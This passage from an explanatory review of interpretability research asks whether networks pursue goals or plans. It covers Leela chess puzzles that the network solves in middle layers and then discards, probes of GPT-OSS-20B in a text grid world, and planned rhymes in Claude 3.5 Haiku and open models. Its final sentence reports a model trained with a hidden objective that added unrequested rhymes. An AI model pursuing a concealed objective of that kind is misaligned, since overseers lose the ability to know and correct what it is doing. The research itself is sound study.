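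$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{LN}\big(k\,h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Att}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{LN}\big(k\,h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Att}$ is the attention step, $\mathrm{FF}$ is a feed-forward step that processes each square separately, $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling and $k$ is a constant. To read layer 8, for example, Sandmann and colleagues set $\mathrm{Att}$ and $\mathrm{FF}$ to zero in all later layers, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the policy head. This gives a probability for every legal move after each layer.

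The policy head was trained to read only the last layer, so its output for earlier layers could have been meaningless. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues had the readouts play against each other. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, the readout of the input scored 351, layer 11 scored 1117, layer 13 scored 1670 and the full network scored 2268. The middle layers' readouts are clearly meaningful, but they play much worse than the full network. Even if the last layer replaces good moves in some puzzles, it improves the network's play overall.

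In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The network instead moves its queen to c8, a quiet move that loses. The network's layers are numbered from 0, and the final output follows layer 14.

| Readout | Capture on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
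| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The winning move's probability nearly reaches 90% before the last two layers lower it. But it was already the top move after layer 0, too early for the network to have worked out the checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues note that the early layers tend to favour captures of any kind. A correct move in a middle layer can therefore come from a crude rule that happens to be right.

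### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the network ranks the correct first move highest after some middle layer but not in its final output. They applied almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues but selected forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They also required the full network to find the rest of the solution once the first move was played for it. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks.

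A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, and over three-quarters of the solutions begin with a check. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead.

The look-ahead found in solved puzzles also operates in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square has an unusually large effect, and the same attention entry in layer 12 matters. Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. However, Sandmann and colleagues had to give these probes the square where the right first move lands, because the network doesn't choose that move. Someone who didn't already know the solution would not know which line to decode.

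Showing that look-ahead caused the network to initially rank the right move first is harder. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the one attention entry removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's most active other entry instead. Also cutting a similar entry in layer 13 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, since the information can travel by other routes. They are good evidence that the network often computes a solution by looking ahead and then discards it, but they don't show that this happens in every forgotten puzzle.

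In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step can have displaced it.

One possible explanation is that training taught the network to prefer the quiet move. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on each forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target would have strongly favoured it. They think these positions most likely never came up in training. The network would then be applying something it learned from other positions, where quiet moves were usually better.

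### Pushing against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they borrowed scores from a 2016 version of Stockfish, a chess program whose authors wrote its evaluation rules by hand. One score measures the safety of the player's own king, for instance, and another measures the opponent's threats. All the scores count upwards for the player, so the second one rises when the threats shrink. For a score $c$ and the readout $\pi_\ell$ of layer $\ell$, they computed the average change that a move would bring:

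$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

In ordinary games between chess programs, the network's early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network against this tendency. Their steering vector is not a difference between two sets of activations, like the cheese vector in the maze network. They calculated how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ would affect $\Delta c_L$, the average change in the score under the full network's policy, and averaged the result over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares. This average gradient $g$ points in the direction that raises the preference for $c$ fastest. The edit is

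$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_\ell\rVert\big]\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Dividing $g$ by its length leaves only its direction, and $\mathbb{E}[\lVert h_\ell\rVert]$ is the average length of the activations. So with $\alpha = -0.5$, the vector added to each square's activation points away from safety and is half as long as the average activation.

The best setting used this strength at layer 13 and reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the network had previously failed, but failed 129 (about 1.5%) of those the network had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. Random vectors did much worse.

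This is good evidence that a tendency towards safe-looking moves keeps the network from choosing many of these solutions. It is weaker evidence about whether or how the network represents safety, because the gradient describes how to change the output. The edit would push the network away from safe moves even if nothing inside it represented safety. Sandmann and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and say they can't describe how the network implements the tendency.

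Puzzles also reward aggression: in 98.3% of the forgotten ones, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues checked for this across 31 of Stockfish's scores and found that those that best identify such moves tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related scores worked considerably better than this relationship predicts.

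With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering can't have restored a solution in those cases, at least not one the readout could detect. It therefore improved puzzle performance partly by removing an obstacle and partly by making the network more aggressive in general, and this improvement doesn't show that the steered network would play better in ordinary games.

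### When the plan, the value head and the move disagree

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. The decoded line also leads to a win. These two signals favor winning and only the chosen move goes against it, but that count alone doesn't show that the network's objective is to win.

However, the 97.0% comes from running the network again on the positions after each move. When the network chooses a move, it has only the original position, where the value head gives an average win probability of 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. In the example above, it gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing before the capture on f1 and a 99.8% chance of winning after it. The value head therefore doesn't contradict the policy head in the run that produces the bad move.

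Sandmann and colleagues found that the two heads fit together numerically as well. If a player chooses moves with probabilities $\pi(m \mid s)$, the value of a position should be the average value of the positions that follow:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

On forgotten puzzles, the value head's win probability is 21.6%, and the sum on the right gives 23.0%. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the correct move, which still has an average probability of 16.9%. We would expect a low value from a forecast about a player who will probably miss the win, so it doesn't suggest that the network is indifferent to winning.

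How much the value head reveals about the objective depends on whether we mean the complete program or the network alone. In the complete program, the search uses the value head to choose moves. With a budget of 8 positions, the program finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it finds it in 99.1%. Leela's designers wrote the preference for winning over losing into the search, so we don't need interpretability to discover it. In the network alone, the value head only makes a prediction, as the critic did in CoinRun when the agent ran past the wall that the critic rated highest.

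The training target shows only which move training would have rewarded, not what the network's objective is. The network's move in a single position could reflect its objective or a mistake. To tell which, we need to know how its choices change when the stakes, the available information or the route to a goal changes.

### A habit, a preference or a misjudgement

One possible explanation is that the network chooses moves to win, but a habit of avoiding risky-looking moves interferes. Sandmann and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, describing a "safety prior" that makes sense in most games but carries over to positions where it is wrong.

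Alternatively, safety could be part of what the network pursues. Its objective might be

$$U = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}) + w\,S$$

where $S$ measures how safe a position is and $w$ is the weight on safety. We can estimate how large $w$ would have to be in the example. By the value head's estimates, the capture on f1 leads to a win probability of 99.8% and almost no risk of losing. Moving the queen to c8 leads to a win probability of 0.3% and a loss probability of 98.9%. The difference in $P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$ is about 1.98, and the largest possible difference is 2. Safety would have to matter about as much as the difference between a certain win and a certain loss.

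An agent with that objective should almost never sacrifice a piece, but 26% of the general puzzles the network solves involve a sacrifice. The moves it plays in forgotten puzzles are also often unsafe in any ordinary sense. On average, it puts 27.0% of its probability on moves that Stockfish evaluates as losing by more than two pawns. If the network does prefer safety, it must be a superficial kind, such as keeping its pieces and avoiding immediate threats.

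This calculation assumes that the network evaluates both moves accurately, but the value head's readings suggest that it may not. Most sacrifices lose, and a network that has learned this could underestimate the few that win. The tendency towards safety would then be an error about which moves win. The word "prior" covers both this kind of error and a habit. If the network does underestimate the sacrifice, it could also have a small preference for safety, because when it rates every move as lost, even a small $w$ could decide between them.

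Three experiments could help to separate these explanations. One would compare positions in which the quiet move gives up different amounts of winning chances, while the winning line stays equally short and easy to find. If the network values safety, it should play the quiet move until the loss passes some fixed threshold, then switch to the sacrifice. If it misjudges sacrifices, its errors should depend mostly on how hard the winning line is to find. If it avoids sacrifices out of habit, its choice should depend on how risky the move looks, even when the quiet move gives up a lot and the win is easy to find.

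Another test would separate a preference for safe positions from a habit of choosing safe moves. Suppose two moves both lead to a draw. One is a sacrifice that forces a completely secure position, and the other is a quiet move that leaves the king exposed for the rest of the game. An agent that prefers safe positions and can look far enough ahead should sacrifice, while an agent that habitually avoids sacrifices should play the quiet move. The existing measurements can't distinguish these two agents because Sandmann and colleagues compared Stockfish's scores only before and after a single move.

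A third experiment would record the value head's output during steering. The edit at layer 13 changes activations that both the policy head and the value head use. If the estimated chance of winning rises together with the probability of the right move, and stays low in similar positions where the sacrifice fails, then steering has probably corrected a misjudgement. If the move changes but the estimate does not, a habit or a preference becomes a more likely explanation for the original move.

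For now, the evidence favours a habit or a misjudgement over a strong preference for safety, mainly because the network does sacrifice when the value head's estimate of its chances is high. A fixed preference would not depend on that estimate.

This doesn't establish that the network's objective is to win, since the policy head learned to predict the search. An agent whose objective was to copy the search would need the same look-ahead, because the search usually finds the winning line. In forgotten puzzles, the network fails at both objectives. The two objectives lead to different moves only when the search is wrong, which happened in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. Researchers could collect more such positions and check whether the network follows the search's mistake or finds the win.

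## A language model navigating a text grid

The maze, Sokoban and chess networks each learned a single game, so any objective they have came from training on it. People can also give a language model a goal in words. Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible in a small grid world shown as text. They then decoded a map of the grid and a series of moves from the model's activations, and checked whether its wrong moves on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map.

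### Wrong moves and a useless key

At each step, the model received the whole grid as rows of symbols and picked one of four directions. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from empty rooms to mazes without loops. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect these results from an agent that is trying to reach the goal and finds larger mazes harder.

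Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

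Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt may be partly responsible, because it explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door. An agent that took this advice too literally would also collect useless keys. Repeating the runs without the advice would help separate these explanations.

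The 75% is also based on few moves, because 97.2% of all moves in those grids were optimal. Some of the non-optimal moves would have led towards the key by chance.

### Decoding the map one square at a time

Arghal and colleagues decoded the map from activations at the last three tokens of the prompt. A token is a word or piece of text that the model processes as a unit. These three tokens are the same in every prompt, so anything their activations encode about the grid must come from earlier in the text. The probe takes the activations from one layer and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Running it on every square produces a map.

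A probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70% of squares correctly. The paper reports 39.1% for a linear probe on 11×11 grids, but a poster by Arghal and colleagues gives 31.6% for that size and 39.1% for 15×15. They conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

The linear probe's design makes this conclusion doubtful. For each label $c$, such as "goal", it computes

$$\text{score}_c(x,y) = w_c \cdot h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c$$

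where $h$ is the activations, $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates, and the other symbols are weights that the probe learns. The term $w_c \cdot h$ is the same for every square of a grid. So the activations can raise or lower the goal's score everywhere at once, but they can't raise it at one square relative to another. This probe would do badly even if the activations encoded the goal's position in a perfectly linear way.

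Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, avoided the problem by using a separate linear probe for each square. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 5×5 grids where the agent discovers obstacles as it moves. The probes correctly labelled 96–98% of squares as free, blocked or not yet seen, compared with about 61% for guessing each square's most common label. This shows that a linear probe can recover a map from this model, but the result may not carry over to 15×15 grids because their grids were smaller and their prompt listed the known squares by coordinates.

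Arghal and colleagues' non-linear probe rarely misses the goal but usually labels too many squares as the goal. Recall is the share of actual goal squares that the probe labels as the goal, and precision is the share of squares it labels as the goal that actually are.

| Grid size | Recall for the goal | Precision for the goal | Best single guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 99% | 30% | 80% |
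| 9×9 | 93% | 18% | 52% |
| 11×11 | 83% | 15% | 37% |
| 13×13 | 94% | 9% | 40% |
| 15×15 | 87% | 7% | 20% |

On a 15×15 grid, the probe marks about 12 squares as the goal (recall divided by precision). These squares tend to lie near the real goal, and the probe's best single guess is less than two squares away on average.

Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents locations only coarsely. But the imprecision may come partly from how they trained the probe. A 15×15 grid has one goal among 225 squares, and they repeated the rare labels in the training data until all labels were equally common. A probe trained this way will predict "goal" far too often on a real grid, even if the activations are fairly precise.

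### The map fades as the model reasons

When Arghal and colleagues read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning instead, the map's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%. Recall for the goal fell from 83% to 56% and precision from 15% to 4%. They suggest that reasoning reorganises the activations to encode less about the grid and more about the next move.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original work, found a similar drop using the same model on a 9×9 grid with a key and a door. The probe located the agent exactly in 34.8% of cases before the model reasoned and 13.1% after.

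They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. By the end, the model may no longer need a map to choose its move, so if the goal's location fades from the map, that doesn't mean the model has stopped pursuing the goal.

### Decoding the next moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the agent's next ten moves. After the agent had reasoned, the decoder predicted the next move correctly in 66.49% of test runs, up from 41.5% before. It predicted longer sequences better before the agent reasoned, getting the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

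A powerful decoder might solve the maze itself, using only the decoded positions of the agent and the walls. To guard against this, Arghal and colleagues made the decoder predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't base later moves on earlier predictions. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers. If the decoder were doing the planning, larger ones should have done better, but the two-layer version did best overall. This is only moderate evidence that the decoder wasn't planning, since 3,000 runs may be too few to train the largest one well.

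Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. The figures of 41.5% and 7.3% imply that, once the first move was right, each later move was right about 65% of the time:

$$\left(\frac{7.3}{41.5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.65$$

Routes through a grid often continue in a straight line and rarely turn back. A decoder that reads only the rough direction of the goal might therefore predict many of the moves by repeating that direction. A better baseline would be a decoder that receives only the first move.

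### Judging a move by the agent's own map

The decoded maps allow a more interesting test. Suppose the agent stands at A in this grid and moves left:

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0 # # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ G _ #
2 # _ # # # _ #
3 # _ _ A _ _ #
4 # # # # # # #
```

The goal is five moves away if the agent goes right and seven if it goes left, so moving left is a mistake. Suppose the decoded map is correct except that it places the goal two squares further left, in column 2. On that map, the goal is five moves away to the left and seven to the right, so an agent that believes the map and wants to reach the goal should move left.

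At every step, Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs account for a substantial fraction of the agent's failures.

They also made the reverse comparison, which weakens this conclusion.

| | 7×7 grids | 15×15 grids |
|---|---|---|
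| Moves that are right on the real grid | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Moves that are right on the decoded map | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| Of moves wrong on the real grid, share right on the map | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Of moves wrong on the map, share right on the real grid | 86.6% | 61.1% |

On 7×7 grids, about 1.3% of moves make sense only on the decoded map, while about 8.6% make sense only on the real grid. On 15×15 grids, both figures are about 13%. Averaged over all grid sizes, the decoded map predicts the agent's moves less well than the real grid does, at 82.5% compared with 86.9%. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does.

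Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred location to a single square. When they judged moves against several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more moves fit the decoded maps than the real grid. But adding candidates makes more moves acceptable regardless of what the agent believes.

The 57.9% should also be compared with chance. In an open room, two of the four moves are optimal unless the goal is in the agent's row or column, so a map with the goal in a random place would make many wrong moves look optimal. Researchers could measure this effect by shifting the real goal in random directions, by the same distances as the probe's errors, and scoring the agent's moves on those maps. Only the excess over that score would be evidence that the agent shares the probe's errors.

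### Another objective, or knowledge left unused

If the example grid also had a useless key in its bottom-left corner, at row 3 and column 1, an agent that knew exactly where the goal was but wanted the key first would also move left. The test assumes that the agent wants to reach the goal, so it would still attribute this move to a false belief if the decoded goal happened to be in column 2. It can show that the moves are consistent with wanting to reach the goal but can't reveal a different objective.

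Armstrong and Mindermann described the same kind of trade-off between an agent's reward and its planner. Here, a different objective can explain the same moves if the agent's beliefs also differ. The decoded map provides some independent evidence, because the probe's training used the real grids but not the agent's moves. Researchers could use the map to compare objectives by computing the best moves on it for an agent trying to reach the goal and for one trying to get the key first. In grids where those moves differ, the agent's actual moves would favour the objective they match better.

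Luo and colleagues' results support a different explanation, in which the agent has the information it needs but doesn't use it. They trained linear probes to predict how far the goal would be after each of the four moves. In 37.5% of states, GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move even though the probe ranked the best one first. For the two Qwen models, the figures were 34.2% and 58.3%. In less than 2% of states, the move was correct and the probe was wrong.

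These probes learned from the correct distances, so they may combine facts about the map into a ranking that the model never computes. Even so, the model's activations contained enough information to find the best move, so a false belief about the map is unlikely to have caused these errors. Okcu and colleagues describe three decisions in which GPT-OSS-20B tried to walk into a wall, although it correctly answered that the way was blocked when they asked in a separate run. Because the runs were separate, the model may not have used that information when it chose the move.

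Okcu and colleagues also combined inverse reinforcement learning with activations. They described each state $s$ by its average activations $\phi(s)$ and assumed that the agent favours moves to states of higher value:

$$g(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s), \qquad p(a \mid s) \propto e^{\,g(T(s,a))}$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to, and the researchers fitted the weights $\theta$ to the agent's actual moves. On new states, the fitted values predicted 45.2% of the moves the agent made after reasoning and 29.2% of those it made without reasoning. In a related experiment with four rooms, training on optimal moves instead of the agent's own raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%.

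The activations thus contain enough information to tell good moves from bad ones, but this method is poor at predicting which moves the agent will make. Okcu and colleagues also inferred the values $g$ from behaviour, using activations to describe the states, rather than finding them inside the model, so the usual limits of inverse reinforcement learning still apply.

### Trying to redirect the agent

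None of this establishes that the agent uses the decoded map. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a copy of a 7×7 grid so that a different move was best, then patched activations from the copy into the run on the original grid. Patching one layer at a time changed the move in none of 456 runs, even at the tokens that spell out the grid. Patching all layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer.

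The successful patches provide little evidence about the goal. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is much like showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer may only copy the other run's decision.

Smaller edits to the model's activations may fail partly because its written reasoning already indicates which move to make. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then forced the model to answer. On average, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that belonged to the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector did.

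Luo and colleagues found that pushing activations along their probe's direction had little effect on the agent's choices. They then tried vectors based on how activations change when a newly discovered obstacle changes the distances to the goal. With these, GPT-OSS-20B solved 64 of 100 maps instead of 58, and the smaller Qwen model solved 30 instead of 14. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patching middle layers reliably changed language models' answers in other spatial tasks. Researchers have also changed the word a model was planning to rhyme with.

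Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) transplanted a goal more directly in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model, a list of steps to carry out, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads whose outputs encode the next step before the model starts writing it. Copying those outputs into a program in another language made the model carry out the same step there in up to 96% of cases. The transplanted goal was a plan target, since each step served a larger task set by the prompt.

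They propose that the model keeps re-reading the task in the prompt and comparing it with what it has written so far, rather than carrying its goal forward from token to token. As evidence, they changed what the heads read from the task description partway through a step, and the model switched to a different step. If GPT-OSS-20B navigates similarly, patching the last tokens of the prompt would leave the original grid available to re-read. The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from those tokens could then be a rough copy that the agent hardly uses.

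### Reading about a goal and pursuing it

The prompt marks the goal with a G and tells the agent to go there. Any model that has read the grid might encode where the G is, whatever it is trying to do. The same probe also finds walls, which the agent isn't trying to reach. On most grids, it finds the goal more reliably than walls. This may be because the goal matters more to the task, but repeating the rare labels when training the probe could produce the same difference.

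Researchers could test whether a probe detects the agent's objective or only the contents of the grid by keeping the grid fixed and changing the instruction. One prompt would tell the agent to reach G, and another would tell it to reach the key and ignore G. If the probe locates G equally well in both cases, it is detecting the grid's contents. Activations that change with the instruction would be better candidates for representing the objective. Swapping them between the two prompts should send the agent to the other square, unless it recovers its original goal by rereading the instruction.

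## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

Steering GPT-OSS-20B towards a particular move in the grid worked no better than adding a random vector. Researchers have had more success with rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

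Lindsey and colleagues found activations representing "rabbit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model chose "rabbit" first and then wrote a line leading up to it. The researchers had expected the model to improvise. Haiku writes one token at a time, so it could have chosen words that made sense and picked a rhyme only at the end.

### Features and attribution graphs

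A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the simplest version, which imitates one layer at a time:

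$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the input to the layer and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's output. The transcoder learns the weights $W$ and $b$, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Training keeps most entries of $z$ at zero for any given token. Each entry is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, and each can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

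An attribution graph traces how these features led to one particular token. To draw it, the researchers replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and add a correction wherever its output differs from theirs. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much the model reads from each earlier token. This makes each feature's effect on later ones linear, so the researchers can calculate it exactly. They then drop the weak connections and group similar features by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method in full.

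Nobody can interpret the corrections in these graphs, and the graphs don't show why the model's attention went where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Because a graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey's team changed features in Haiku itself and observed what it wrote.

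### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

For the carrot couplet, the graphs suggest the following steps:

1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features are active at the line break.
3. As the model writes the second line, the "rabbit" features promote other features that usually come before phrases such as "like a". This helps produce "like".
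4. Just before the last word, the "rabbit" features activate features that make the model output "rabbit".

The third step is the best evidence of a plan. The word "like" doesn't need to rhyme with anything, so we wouldn't expect a feature for "rabbit" to influence it if the model were improvising the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model changed the middle of the line too and ended it with "a powerful habit".

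The researchers also took a feature for "green" from another poem and injected it while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the line break. Then they injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, the model had originally followed a line ending in "light" with one ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

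The 70% measures how often the model writes towards a word that someone else has inserted, not how often it picks a word in advance by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

### Telling a plan from improvisation

Some researchers count any successful prediction of later text as evidence of planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its response. The probes predicted features of the response better than chance, including its length, the animal that would appear in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question.

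Hanna and Ameisen object that this standard is too weak. A probe could predict the later output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model has no need to plan. They repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They paired prompts that led to different animals and patched the last token's activations from one prompt into the other at every layer. Fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept their original one. This is good evidence that the last token does not control the choice of animal. It doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, because the model could still read the earlier tokens of the original prompt, as GPT-OSS-20B may have done with the grid.

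Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it both to write the word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In one test, they had Alibaba's Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

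The larger models had features for words like "accountant" before they wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed. These effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the "accountant" feature seems to act largely through other features that favour "a" or "an", rather than by resembling the output direction for "an".

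In a similar test about animals leaving a group, small models could work out that one dog remained but did not adjust the verb to suit the upcoming word, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for longer texts. A feature counts as a plan for a later word if it promotes that word and if suppressing the feature at an earlier point changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later word disappear. If a feature affects the word only just before the model writes it, the paper calls this improvisation.

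Researchers gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test for planning. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where the model seems to have combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to". So we can't tell from a finished couplet whether the model planned the rhyme.

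The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. When the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature for the "1" it would write eight tokens later was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its tests. The model improvised in other tasks, and sometimes at the next token.

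Almost any early change of wording can change the rest of a text, so a later word may disappear even if the suppressed feature was not a plan for it. Nainani and colleagues exclude nonsensical outputs, but a sensible continuation can also lose the word by accident. The test is therefore more convincing in cases like the sorting task, where the new text is what we would expect from a model without a plan to write "1".

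### How common planned rhymes are

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the Plan?*. They steered each model from one rhyme towards another by changing its activations at a single token. Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, and they conclude that this kind of planning is universal. Steering the line break, where Haiku keeps its planned words, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

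Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar split by patching. They used five pairs of first lines with different rhymes and patched either the last word or the line break. The table shows how often the second line took on the copied rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
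| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma 3 27B used the information there. In that model, five attention heads carry most of it from the last word of the first line to the line break. The other models seem to go back to that last word when producing the rhyme.

Jacopin (2026) at first reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that Haiku's result held in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, however, changing the line break has no effect in these models. The injected word appeared only when Jacopin changed the final token of the prompt. In the paper's worked example, the rhyme comes right after that token, so the result would count as improvisation by Nainani and colleagues' standard.

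Editing the last word of the first line is almost the same as giving the model a different first line, so a changed rhyme doesn't by itself show that the model stored a plan. A model that keeps rereading "grab it" could still prepare for the rhyme as it writes the second line, so the words in the middle of that line are better evidence.

Maar and colleagues tested those words by deleting the first line and the final rhyme, then asking each model to finish what was left. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. The poem's topic could explain part of this, since a line about evening may well end in "night" without any planning. But when they steered the models towards a new rhyme without changing the first line, the models completed the shortened lines with the new rhyme about as often.

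Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in Qwen-3. They steered the models towards a new rhyme and had them finish either the original second line or one written under the same steering. The models reached the new rhyme about equally often from both lines, which suggests that the steered line had not prepared for it.

The two results may be compatible. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, a steered line ends "bathed in a golden light", and the words before "light" make it likely. A model could pass their test by preparing only the last phrase. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short plans in the larger Qwen-3 models, such as a feature for "night" that becomes active before the model writes "in the night". Most of the open models may therefore plan a few words at a time, while Haiku and perhaps Gemma 3 27B can plan from the start of the line.

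### What the rhyme is for

In Haiku's couplet, "rabbit" is a plan target that the model chose for this line only. The model's objective might be to rhyme, to please the reader or to predict likely text. All three lead to "rabbit" here, because a reader who asks for a rhyming couplet wants a rhyme and most texts introduced as rhyming couplets contain one. A rhyme can also serve an objective unrelated to the poem. Lindsey and colleagues describe a model trained with a hidden objective, which led it to add unrequested rhymes to finished poems.

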